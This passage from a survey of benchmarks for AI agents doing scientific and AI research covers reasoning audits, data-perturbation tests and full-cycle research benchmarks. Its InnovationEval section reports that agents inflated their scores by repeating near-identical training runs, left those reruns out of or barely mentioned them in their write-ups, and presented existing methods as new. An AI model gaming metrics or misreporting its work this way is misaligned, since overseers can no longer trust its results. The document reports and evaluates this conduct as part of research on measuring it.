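An agent can arrive at a correct model through its experiments, from memory or by guessing. Suppose it submits the chemist's levelling-off law, $v = 10S/(5+S)$. The submission would be the same whether the agent noticed that the speed stopped rising at high concentrations, or assumed from the start that the reaction would level off, as many catalysed reactions do, and used a fitting program to find the 10 and the 5.

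A wrong model is just as ambiguous. An agent that submits $v = 2S$ may never have measured above $S = 1$. It may also have measured at $S = 50$ and then miscalculated, or noticed that the reading contradicted its law and dismissed it as noise. The exchange test in *Unsatz* can show whether an agent's data were good enough to fit the right law, but not how the agent interpreted them.

Researchers have tried three ways to find out more.

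| Method | What the researcher does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Read the record | Grades what the agent wrote and did during the run | The writing may not reflect how the agent decided |
| Ask for predictions | Has the agent predict new results after each round | The questions can give away the answer |
| Change the data | Reruns the agent on edited data to see whether its answer changes | Takes several runs, and somebody must know the right response to each edit |

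### What agents do with their results

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. In four, the agent mostly has to carry out a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or operating a real atomic force microscope. A fifth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, requires a search through many possible routes. In the other three, which come closest to the full experimental cycle, the agent identifies unknown ions by adding reagents to a limited sample, works out a molecule's structure from its spectra, or infers a hidden network of resistors by measuring the resistance between pairs of points.

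The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, each in two simple harnesses, one of which was ReAct. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step in 626 of the ReAct records, which include the agent's written thoughts, as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, update or commitment. In a second pass, Claude linked related steps, such as a result and the judgement it informed. Software then searched the linked steps for patterns, such as a result with no link to anything later, which meant the agent had ignored it.

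| Share of records containing the pattern | All | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored a result | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Never revised a hypothesis | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revised a hypothesis because of evidence | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

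The 68% is the share of records in which the agent ignored at least one result, so it grows with the length of the record. An agent that overlooks 5% of its results will overlook at least one in 23% of runs with five results, but in 64% of runs with twenty. This may be why Claude, the best performer of the three, has the worst figure, since it also made the most tool calls. The coding rules also raise the figure, because every tool output counts as evidence, even a list of files, and coders are told to leave out a link when in doubt. Ignoring a result is also not always a mistake. The agents in SlowLab did not use their mid-season readings, but the optimiser that did use them earned no more.

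The 71% has a similar problem, because an agent that guesses right the first time has nothing to revise.

Three experts checked the labels on 25 records and agreed with Claude 95.7% of the time. They seem to have judged labels and links that Claude had already made. This is a good way to catch wrong links but can easily overlook missing ones, and the figure for ignored results depends entirely on missing links.

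Individual records are more convincing than the totals. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspected that an unknown molecule was an isopropyl ester. It simulated the ester's spectrum and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had three. It wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but two messages later it submitted the isopropyl ester, reasoning that simulations can have errors.

In the experiments by Ríos-García and colleagues, good reasoning habits were uncommon across all tasks and models. For example, agents ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in no more than 10% of records in any group of tasks. The researchers conclude that agents reason in the same way regardless of task or model, but their figures only partly support this. Agents ignored results in 82% of the records on procedural tasks and in 60% of those on the three most experimental ones, and Claude revised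 its hypotheses in response to evidence three times as often as GPT-OSS did.

### The model or the harness?

If agents reason badly, a designer will want to know whether a better harness would help. Ríos-García and colleagues built a statistical model to predict which runs succeed, and divided up the variation that it explained:

- 41.4% came from the language model's reasoning ability in that domain, as estimated from a separate set of 20 to 25 questions.
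- 30.1% came from the task and how open-ended it was.
- 1.5% came from the harness.

(The paper's abstract attributes the 41.4% to "the base model", but the figure covers only this estimate of reasoning ability.)

These shares depend on which models and harnesses the researchers compared. The three language models differ a lot, while the two harnesses are nearly the same, because both feed each result back to the model and prompt it for the next action. The harness's small share is therefore weak evidence about more elaborate harnesses, which Ríos-García and colleagues left outside the scope of their study.

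They also gave agents a head start by replaying the first steps of an earlier successful run and then letting the agent take over. On procedural tasks such as training a predictor, one or two replayed steps raised the success rate. On identifying ions and molecules, the head start helped only when it covered all but the last one or two steps, so a good first experiment was evidently not enough to lead agents to the answer on these tasks.

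### Scoring four steps of planning

*Beyond Accuracy* grades written reasoning on a narrower task. The agent only has to choose five experiments to identify one of 20 catalytic mechanisms, and software does the fitting.

The strongest of the ten agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified the mechanism in 61% of the 200 systems, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 52%. Spreading the five experiments evenly with a Latin hypercube design gave 46.5%, and Bayesian optimisation gave 42.5%. Five of the ten agents did no better than the evenly spread design, and Qwen3-32B, at 39.5%, did worse than both baselines. A program that simulated the candidate mechanisms to find the most informative experiment beat every agent.

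Two language models then graded 120 pieces of reasoning per agent, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each of four steps. Nearly all the agents scored well on updating their beliefs, though this step was easier because the software had just shown them which mechanisms fitted best. Most could also tell the leading mechanisms apart. The weaker agents fell behind mainly on designing experiments and predicting the results.

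Two answers about the same reaction show what the graders were looking for. In the first, which got full marks, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to distinguish a mechanism that needs a second molecule of the starting material from two in which the catalyst must first become active. It proposed a run with very little starting material and predicted that the reaction would stall under the first mechanism but continue under the other two. A weaker agent correctly noted that two of its candidate mechanisms differed in whether the catalyst's activation was reversible. But it proposed adding some of the product, which does not directly test reversibility, and predicted only that this might affect one of the two.

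Across the ten agents, grades for experiment design correlated more strongly with accuracy (rank correlation 0.92) than grades for prediction did (0.74). With so few agents, this may just mean that better models are better at everything. The graders also never saw whether a proposed experiment turned out to be informative, so a poor choice could get full marks if it was described persuasively.

### Asking for predictions after every round

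An agent can bluff an explanation more easily than a prediction. BBQ-Bench, by Wu, Zhang and Zhang, tests agents on 20 hidden functions, ten on numbers and ten on strings of letters. In each round, the agent submits inputs, sees the outputs and updates a page of notes. It must then predict the outputs for a set of test inputs. The task ends when every prediction is right, or after a maximum of 20 or 30 rounds. Researchers can therefore see whether the agent found the rule and in which round.

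Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the ten models, at 92.5%. It and GPT-5.1 beat the average of 12 first-year MIT students, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the students. The comparison isn't quite even because the students had to write out the rule, whereas the models only had to predict outputs, and the test inputs sometimes gave the rule away. For example, GPT-5.1 switched from a theory about repeated letters to the correct rule immediately after noting that many of the test inputs contained "ab".

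Agents also have an incentive to guess when wrong answers carry little penalty. Gemini 3 Pro found $6x^3 - 9x^2 + 2x + 3$ after four queries. Four points are enough to fix the coefficients of a cubic, but they leave none to check that the function is a cubic. A wrong guess would only have used up a round, so guessing was sensible here, though it would be risky in a laboratory.

Wu and colleagues conclude from reading the records that failing agents often settled on a false hypothesis early and then collected data that could not refute it. One hidden function shifts the alphabetically lowest letter of a string forward by one place in the alphabet, the second-lowest by two, and so on. GPT-4.1 kept submitting strings already in alphabetical order and decided that the shift depended on a letter's position from the left.

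| Input | True rule | GPT-4.1's rule |
|---|---|---|
| ace | beh | beh |
| eca | heb | fed |

The two rules always agree on a string such as "ace". GPT-4.1 submitted only strings of this kind until its last few queries, and when it tried a string in a different order, it failed to notice that the output contradicted its rule. GPT-5.1 made a similar mistake on another function. It decided early that only repeated letters mattered, filled its queries with a's and b's, and was still pursuing the wrong idea after 100 queries.

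These are hand-picked cases from a small study with two to eight runs per model, so they don't show how common the problem is. But Claude Opus 4.7 made the same kind of mistake in DiscoverPhysics when it ran shorter and shorter experiments on a reversing force.

### Changing the data

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) directly tested whether agents' answers depend on the evidence. It used multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark on single-cell biology, which measures gene activity in individual cells. One question asks which of four genes identifies the cells that line blood vessels in a tendon. The official answer is PECAM1, which is much more active in those cells than in others in the data.

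For each question, Zhang and Li made three edited versions of the data files:

- In the **neutral** version, they shuffled the rows and renamed the samples, so the answer should stay the same.
- In the **withdrawn** version, they removed the evidence for the official answer, in this case by deleting PECAM1.
- In the **reversed** version, they made the data support another option. In this case they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7.

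They checked every version by recalculating the statistic that decides the question. They also cleaned the files after an agent in an early trial discovered a swap from a file name left in the metadata.

A correct answer then counts as grounded in the evidence only if the agent also responds to both of the damaging edits. Let $a$ be the agent's answer on the original data and $k$ the official answer. Let $a_w$ and $a_r$ be its answers on the withdrawn and reversed data, and $k_r$ the option that the reversed data support. The evidence-grounded accuracy is

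$$\text{EGA} = \Pr\big[\,a = k \ \text{ and } \ (a_w \neq a \ \text{ or the agent says the data cannot decide}) \ \text{ and } \ a_r = k_r\,\big]$$

These are the results on 18 questions. Biomni is a harness for biomedical research.

| | Correct with the data | Correct with no data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
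| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni with Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | Not tested | 67% | 39% |

The agents could answer most of the questions without opening a file, and access to the data raised accuracy by only about 12 percentage points for the three Claude models. Neutral edits made no difference beyond ordinary variation between runs. Haiku, the least accurate agent, had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, partly because it often changed its answer when the evidence was removed but didn't say that anything was missing. Under a stricter rule that requires the agent to say that evidence is missing, every agent's score fell to between 17% and 28%.

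On the PECAM1 question, all 16 runs gave the official answer, both with the original data and after Zhang and Li had deleted that gene from the data. Opus 5.5 wrote that PECAM1 was missing from the data and picked it as "the only option left". When PAX7 had the telltale pattern instead of PECAM1, only five runs chose PAX7.

Some of this behaviour is reasonable. The agents had to pick an option, and an agent that picked the official answer after ruling out the other three genes used the data, even though it failed the test. Biologists also know PECAM1 as a marker of these cells, so one who saw PAX7 in its place might well suspect a labelling error. Zhang and Li reply that most of the runs that kept the official answer never mentioned a conflict. They also point to reversals that would not surprise a biologist, such as a change in the proportions of cell types. Agents followed these reversals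 only slightly more often, in 67% of runs compared with 61% overall for the Claude models.

Their best evidence that the agents' memory interferes with their analysis comes from hiding names, as PhysGym did with physics variables. In ten questions about genes, they replaced every gene's name with a meaningless code. The Claude models' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, but their accuracy with data barely changed. The models also followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. So the agents could do the analysis, and mostly did once they had no remembered answer to rely on.

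On problems that an agent cannot recall, it can instead follow the evidence and still get the answer wrong. The Claude models were usually wrong on four synthetic genetics problems, with Opus 5.5 correct in 42% of its runs and Haiku in none. When Zhang and Li edited the data so that the true answer changed in a known way, the agents' answers changed to match about as often as two runs on the same data agreed. Many of the wrong answers therefore came from agents that followed the evidence but were not precise enough to pass.

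The study tests only the analysis step of the cycle, because all these tasks supply the data. It also covers few questions. Of the 193 in that part of BAISBench, Zhang and Li found 22 that a single statistic could decide, and they dropped four of those because the data did not support the official answer. The same idea can work when agents choose their own experiments, as in TwinLab-Bench, where most conclusions matched the altered facts. But two such runs soon diverge, because different results lead agents to make different requests, so it is harder to tell which piece of evidence an agent failed to follow.

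### Whether scorers notice

A scorer that rewards reasoning from evidence should rate an agent that follows the reversed data above one that sticks to the old answer. Zhang and Li compared pairs of such runs and calculated how often each scorer did this, counting ties as half.

| Scorer | Preferred the run that followed the data |
|---|---|
| Official score | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as judge | 12% |
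| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, told to grade the use of evidence | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told to grade the use of evidence | 73% |

The official score was bound to fail because its answer key was now wrong. Under ordinary instructions, the judges also marked the agent's analysis against the key, even though they could see the analysis itself. Different instructions largely fixed this, but the judges still gave some credit to agents that kept the official answer after the evidence for it was gone.

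Each agent had to state whether the data supported its answer, and these statements were surprisingly useful. Among runs on reversed data, 84% of those that followed the evidence claimed full support, compared with 13% of those that kept the old answer. A designer can collect this statement with almost no extra work. Zhang and Li also tried adding "the provided data are insufficient" to the options. This more than halved the credit that agents got for the official answer on withdrawn data, without changing their accuracy on the original data.

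### Making agents check their hypotheses

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* presents EpiCompass, a harness that keeps track of evidence that agents might otherwise lose track of. Each time the agent runs an experiment or proposes a law, EpiCompass reruns the laws proposed so far on the accumulated results and marks whether each result supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each law. The language model then reads these marks and rates how likely each law is. When it needs a new hypothesis, it drafts four and picks one. It has to review the whole history before it can submit a final answer.

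The study compares EpiCompass with ReAct on NewtonBench, the enzyme tasks from LLM-AutoSciLab, and DiscoverPhysics, with the same limits on experiments.

| | NewtonBench, exact law | Enzyme tasks, exact law | DiscoverPhysics, explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 47% → 61% | 64% → 79% | 0.30 → 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 38% → 53% | 88% → 90% | 0.54 → 0.51 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67% → 72% | 69% → 85% | 0.41 → 0.42 |

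Any harness that adds checks would produce some of this gain. Popper, which makes the agent try to falsify its law before submitting it, raised Flash-Lite's score on NewtonBench to 54%. On DiscoverPhysics, EpiCompass cut prediction error by a factor of ten to more than a hundred compared with ReAct, but two of the three models explained the physics about as well as they did with ReAct or slightly worse. All three models are fairly small or cheap, and stronger ones may need less help.

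The study classified Flash-Lite's mistakes on 243 NewtonBench runs. With EpiCompass, the share of runs in which the agent kept a hypothesis despite recognising contrary evidence fell from 15.7% to 9.5%. Claims that its own data did not support fell from 25.1% to 19.8%, while failures to explore widely enough fell less, from 16.9% to 14.8%. The 15.7% is far below the 71% of records in which Ríos-García and colleagues found no revision, largely because it includes only cases where the agent had seen a reason to revise.

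Removing the parts of EpiCompass one after another had different effects on different tasks. On NewtonBench, drafting several hypotheses made the largest difference, at 7 points, compared with about 3 each for tracking beliefs and for the final review. On the enzyme tasks, tracking beliefs added 11 points and drafting several hypotheses added none. The order of removal may affect these numbers.

*Beyond Accuracy* tested a simpler remedy by instructing nine agents to work through the paper's four steps explicitly. All nine got better grades for their written predictions, but their accuracy changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. The agents already had software that compared every mechanism with the data, so the instructions gave them no new information to reason from. EpiCompass does add information, because it shows an agent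 contradictions that the agent has overlooked.

### Does the written reasoning show how the agent decided?

A language model's account of its reasoning is itself generated text, and it may leave out what actually produced the answer. Zhang and Li cite earlier work that found such omissions, and they prove a more general point. Two agents can write the same words, run the same code and give the same answer on a dataset, even though only one of them would change its answer if the data changed. No judge who sees only the run on the original data can tell them apart. The proof rules out certainty, but a record of the run can still make one explanation much more likely than another.

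Several results in these studies support the objection. In one record from Ríos-García and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂ and retrieved a list of 20 candidates that included the right one. It wrote "Looking back at the isomers list" and then tested a molecule that cannot have been on the list, because it has only 16 carbon atoms. A grader who trusted that statement would have credited the agent with using its evidence.

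*Beyond Accuracy* also withheld the definitions of the 20 mechanisms, leaving two agents with only labels and fit scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell only from 61% to 60.5%. It had written detailed arguments about catalysts and intermediates, yet it chose about equally good experiments when it couldn't make those arguments. It may have switched to another strategy that worked about as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have relied more on the definitions, since its accuracy fell from 57.5% to 44%.

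Wu and colleagues ran a similar test to see whether GPT-4.1's notes were keeping it stuck on a false rule about letter positions, which appeared in them round after round. The model did no better when they deleted the notes between rounds, so the notes weren't needed to sustain the mistake. In ten runs it found the correct rule once, from the examples supplied at the start, before it had made any queries. They conclude that the one-sided data misled the model.

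However, agents' statements clearly carry some information about how they reached their answers, since their reports of whether the data supported an answer separated the two groups of runs well. Written reasoning is probably most trustworthy when it counts against the agent, as when Claude noted the mismatch in its spectrum and submitted the molecule anyway. An agent has little reason to invent a contradiction, but it can easily describe careful reasoning that it didn't do.

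A designer can avoid much of the problem by checking what agents did instead of what they wrote. One simple check is to test the submitted model against the agent's own data. GPT-4.1's inverse-square law for NewtonBench would have failed this check because two of the agent's readings contradicted it. The check needs no judge or extra runs, and it separates agents that overlooked their evidence from agents that never collected the evidence they needed. It cannot catch a wrong model that fits all the data the agent has collected. GPT-4.1's rule about letter positions, for example, fit all its data until the agent tried an unsorted string.

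## Full-cycle tests in which the experiment is a computer program

AI research suits full-cycle tests because most of its experiments are computer programs. An agent testing whether a training trick works can write the code, run it and measure the accuracy. It needs no simulator or table of recorded measurements, so its results are real and it can try anything it can program within its budget. Many AI papers also come with public data and code, which gives benchmark designers a large supply of tasks.

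The drawback is that the designers of these benchmarks don't know the true answer in advance. Unlike the designer of a simulated enzyme, who knows its reactions, they can't know beforehand how a language model's accuracy depends on the length of a document. The benchmarks therefore score an agent against a published conclusion, a performance figure or an expert reviewer's judgement.

### EXP-Bench

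*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 461 tasks built from 51 papers published in 2024 at NeurIPS and ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. The agent receives a research question, an outline of the method, and the paper's code without the scripts that ran the experiment. It has 40 minutes to design the experiment, complete and run the code, and state a conclusion.

A language model first checks the agent's logs for cheating, such as opening the paper, retrieving old versions of the code or making up data. The benchmark then gives four scores:

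- **Design** is the share of the paper's design criteria that the agent's plan meets, such as which settings to vary and which to hold constant.
- **Code** is the share of the required components that the agent's program contains.
- **Execution** records whether the program runs in a clean copy of the environment and produces the expected output.
- **Conclusion** records whether the agent's answer agrees with the paper's.

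The same language model grades everything except execution. These are the results for four of the seven combinations of harness and model:

| | Design | Code | Execution | Conclusion | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with o3-mini | 18.4% | 20.3% | 15.0% | 21.0% | 0.5% |
| OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.0% | 35.0% | 33.2% | 13.4% | 0.4% |
| OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20.6% | 26.2% | 9.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
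| IterativeAgent with Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.4% | 20.6% | 25.2% | 2.2% | 0% |

Kon and colleagues ran the code from only some attempts, 420 for o3-mini and 235 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The top two joint rates therefore probably represent only two successes and one success, respectively. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the 0.5% rate is a poor guide to how current agents would perform.

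The agents' most common coding failure was leaving out an essential component. Execution failed most often because software was missing or misconfigured. Some conclusions also lacked a supporting comparison. For example, one agent credited a technique with improving a compressed model but didn't compare the result with a model compressed the same way without the technique.

### How four moderate rates become a tiny one

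Suppose an agent gets each of four steps right on 30% of tasks, and success at one step has no bearing on success at the others. It gets all four right on

$$0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.0081$$

or 0.8% of tasks. If it improves to 80% on each step, the joint rate rises to 41%, about fifty times higher. A joint rate near zero can therefore hide real ability at the separate steps, and it can rise very quickly as agents improve.

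Multiplying the success rates of individual steps gives the wrong rate for completing all of them if the steps depend on each other, as they usually do. If four steps each have a 30% success rate, the joint rate can be anywhere from zero, when no task succeeds at every step, to 30%, when the same tasks succeed at every step. With four rates of 80%, it can be anywhere from 20% to 80%. The product is always right only when each rate after the first is calculated from just the attempts that passed every earlier step.

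Multiplying the step scores in EXP-Bench also does not give the joint rate, because the design and code scores are average shares of criteria met. An agent could score 18% on design by meeting 18% of the criteria on every task, without ever producing a complete design. Multiplying o3-mini's four scores gives 0.12%, about a quarter of its actual joint rate. The scores cover different sets of attempts, too. On reinforcement learning tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rises from 2% to 3% when execution is added to the requirements, which could not happen if both figures covered the same attempts.

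Kon and colleagues also added the requirements one at a time for the attempts they executed. The average score was 20.6% with only the check for cheating, 3.7% when the design and conclusion also had to be right, 0.4% when the code also had to be complete, and 0.2% when it also had to run. About one in nine attempts with the right design and conclusion therefore had complete code. The rest reached the published conclusion through a different experiment or without doing one. Kon and colleagues noticed that agents in OpenHands often gave plausible answers without running anything, which is a good reason to require the steps together.

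### FIRE-Bench

Unlike EXP-Bench, *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does not give the agent an outline of the method. The agent receives a research question, datasets and evaluation criteria, and has to design the experiment itself. The 30 main tasks come from papers on how language models behave.

In one task, the agent must find out how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information sits in a long input. In the published result, accuracy is highest when the information is at the start or end and lowest when it is in the middle.

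A language model splits the agent's conclusion and the published one into separate claims and compares them. For example, the published finding might become two claims, "accuracy is highest at the start and end" and "accuracy is lowest in the middle". If an agent reports "accuracy is lowest in the middle" and "larger models are less affected", one of its two claims matches one of the two published claims, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 50%. The claim about larger models counts against the agent even if it is true.

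Wang and colleagues ran most of their experiments in August 2025, with three attempts per task. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest average F1, 46.7%. Codex with GPT-5 scored 41.9%, and OpenHands scored 37.9% with GPT-5 and 31.9% with o4-mini. Repeated attempts often gave very different results. On the task about long inputs, OpenHands with o4-mini averaged 57% with a standard deviation of 40.5 points. Three of the agents also tried ten tasks from computer vision and the analysis of neural networks, and all three agents averaged below 25%.

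The agents did worst on tasks that needed a controlled comparison. One source paper tests whether a patient's race changes a language model's medical predictions. Its researchers removed every racial cue from the clinical notes, added a single racial label, and compared predictions across labels. All four agents skipped the first step and added labels to notes that still contained other racial cues, so they could not isolate the label's effect. Two scored zero and none scored above 34.2%. Across the benchmark, Wang and colleagues traced most errors to planning and drawing conclusions, and fewer to the code.

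An agent could also find the answer online, because the source papers are public and Wang and colleagues did not block access to them. The researchers inspected the records and saw no agent looking up its paper. They also found that agents had no consistent advantage on papers published before their model's training cutoff, but some groups in this comparison contain only one or two tasks, so it could easily miss an effect.

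### ResearchGym

A benchmark that scores performance doesn't have to rely on a published conclusion. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) uses five papers from 2025 that each introduce a new method. It keeps each paper's data, scoring scripts and the older methods used for comparison, but removes the new method. The agent has to invent a method that beats the best older one. The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, which usually apply the method to different data. The agent's web search blocks 160 pages related to the papers.

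GPT-5 had three attempts at each task, with a limit of 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It beat the best older method in one of 15 attempts and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The table shows its best attempts on three of the tasks. Higher is better for all three.

| | Best older method | Withheld new method | GPT-5's best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining predictions from time series, first measure | 0.448 | 0.463 | 0.589 |
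| The same attempt, second measure | 0.573 | 0.602 | 0.525 |
| Learning new categories without forgetting old ones, accuracy | 86.8% | 88.0% | 80.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, average return | 3,395 | 4,102 | 1,407 |

The successful attempt, on time series, clearly beat the withheld method on one measure but did worse than the older method on the other. The accuracy of 80.4% was 91% of what the new method achieved, but the agent would have scored higher by submitting the older method it had been given.

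Garikaparthi and colleagues then told the agent the main idea of the withheld method, to see whether a lack of ideas was its only problem. On a task about text from materials science, this raised the agent's score from at most 49% of the withheld method's to 83%, which was still below the older method's score. In the reinforcement learning task, the agent described the idea correctly in its plan, but its program never generated the training data the idea depends on, and the average return fell to 71. There was only one such attempt per task, but the results suggest that carrying out an idea was at least as hard for GPT-5 as finding one.

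The agents' own ideas also varied little. In more than 20 attempts at the task about learning new categories, they proposed the same combination of two known techniques under different names. Another 12 hours and $10 didn't improve the best attempts, because the agents spent most of the extra time on retries.

Two newer agents, given twice the time and money, completed more of the sub-tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code completed 43% and GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex completed 63%. But Garikaparthi and colleagues found that both had much the same weaknesses as GPT-5.

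### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review what the agent wrote. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a tabular model no longer resemble its training data.

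The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, run in a harness called OpenClaw. For each question, it had $3,000 of model use, additional computing credit, and six days, including a one-day extension. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers gave the persona paper a 2 and the table paper a 1, and rejected both.

**The agents had little trouble with the engineering.** They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines, and the only technical problem that needed human help was a bug in the harness. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made forecasts beforehand had expected errors that the agents couldn't resolve. Many failures in EXP-Bench came from software that would not run, so current agents would probably do much better on that benchmark.

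**The agents gave up too early on their better ideas.** In the table project, the agent considered six approaches and ruled out each one within 14 hours, using small tests. It had about 110 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different approach, and it finally argued that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that inference "a huge leap". In the persona project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

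The agents could also request reviews from a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both projects ended with more than half of the money for model use unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the agent spent all $3,000 in just over two days, but it also ended with a weak negative result.

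Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents fail at such work. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to produce a paper even if they made no progress, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, add that they are known for their position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could have influenced how they ran the study. Still, the scores were far from the borderline, and the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human ones.

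Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the papers, and the agents dropped attractive claims that their data contradicted.

### Inflated gains in InnovationEval

The agents in a later study by the research group Epoch AI were less honest. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which an agent has to invent a training technique. The study compares the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

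On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the starting method. But its technique slowed training down, and at equal training times the part that counted as a real change of method achieved only 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. (Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have held it back.)

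Both models inflated their scores by repeating almost identical training runs. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average by luck alone. The transcripts show that both models understood this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own reruns in its write-up at all. Both also presented methods based on existing work as new. Owen and Bye leave open how much of this was deliberate, but either way they had to check every result themselves.

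The different tasks may explain why only one of the studies found inflated results. In InnovationEval, the agent must raise a number, and reruns raise it. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to satisfy a reviewer and were told to double-check their helpers' results. The two studies also used mostly different models, so the cause is uncertain.

Owen and Bye later tested two models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO, but did not mention SDPO in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several poor results. Knowing the idea was again not enough for either model to match the original.

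### Which tests reward a change of plan

In all five tests, the agent runs code, gets real results, and can change what it does next in response. The tests differ in how much of the plan they leave to the agent and in what they reward.

| | What the agent decides | Limit | What it hands in | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXP-Bench | Details of a given method | 40 minutes | Design, code and conclusion | The paper's design, code and conclusion |
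| FIRE-Bench | The whole experiment | No fixed limit on the main tasks | A conclusion | The paper's conclusion |
| ResearchGym | A new method and how to test it | 12 hours and $10 for GPT-5 | A working method | A score that the agent can check at any time |
| Kirgis and colleagues | The approach and all experiments | 6 days and $3,000, plus computing | A paper | Review by authors of the original paper |
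| InnovationEval, Owen and Bye | A new method and how to test it | 3,000 processor hours | A method and a write-up | The gain from a human method |

EXP-Bench mainly rewards carrying out a given plan. An agent that changed the experiment because of a surprising early result would lose marks for design and code.

ResearchGym and InnovationEval mainly reward improving the score on a known metric. An agent can do that by trying variations and keeping whatever scores best, without a hypothesis about why it works. ResearchGym barely meets the last condition on the checklist, that the agent can't see the standard it is judged by, because the agent can run the official scoring script while it works.

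FIRE-Bench and the study by Kirgis and colleagues come closest to the full cycle. FIRE-Bench scores only the conclusion, so a high score doesn't show that the agent revised anything. Kirgis and colleagues read the records and could see whether agents revised their plans, but the reading took their team more than a hundred hours for a handful of runs.

### When the answer key is a published paper

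The conclusions of a paper accepted at a leading conference can still be wrong. NeurIPS, for example, tells its reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but not to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021, the conference had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review. Acceptance therefore depends partly on luck, though these experiments didn't measure how many published conclusions are false.

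Kon and colleagues checked some of their answers by running the original code and comparing its output with the paper's. This check catches results that can't be reproduced but misses flawed experiments, which give the same misleading result every time.

An agent's conclusion can also differ from the paper's and still be valid. A finding about language models may hold for the models in the original paper but not for others, and two sound experiments can reveal different aspects of the same behaviour. EXP-Bench is the most likely to mark valid work as wrong because it also compares the agent's design and code with the paper's. ResearchGym avoids this problem by accepting any method that scores well.

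Wang and colleagues tried to measure the problem by sorting the claims that FIRE-Bench had marked wrong. Depending on the agent, between 4.5% and 10.9% of these claims were plausible alternatives that the paper's results did not support. Most of the others contradicted the paper or were unrelated to the question. The researchers conclude that agents rarely lose marks for a valid discovery.

That is reassuring about alternative answers, but not about papers whose conclusions are wrong. If a published conclusion is false, Wang and colleagues count an agent's correct conclusion as a clear error because it contradicts the paper. Contradictions made up 42–71% of the claims marked wrong. Most are probably the agents' mistakes, since their experiments often lacked basic controls, but the sorting can't confirm this because it relies on the paper being correct.

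A designer could investigate the contradictions by repeating both experiments on the same models and by having someone compare the two designs without knowing which one was published. Checking every claim this way would be too expensive, but checking a sample would give an estimate of how often a contradiction is due to an error in the answer key. Because the experiments are programs, repeating them would cost far less than repeating experiments in a chemistry laboratory.

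## How far a score can be trusted outside the benchmark

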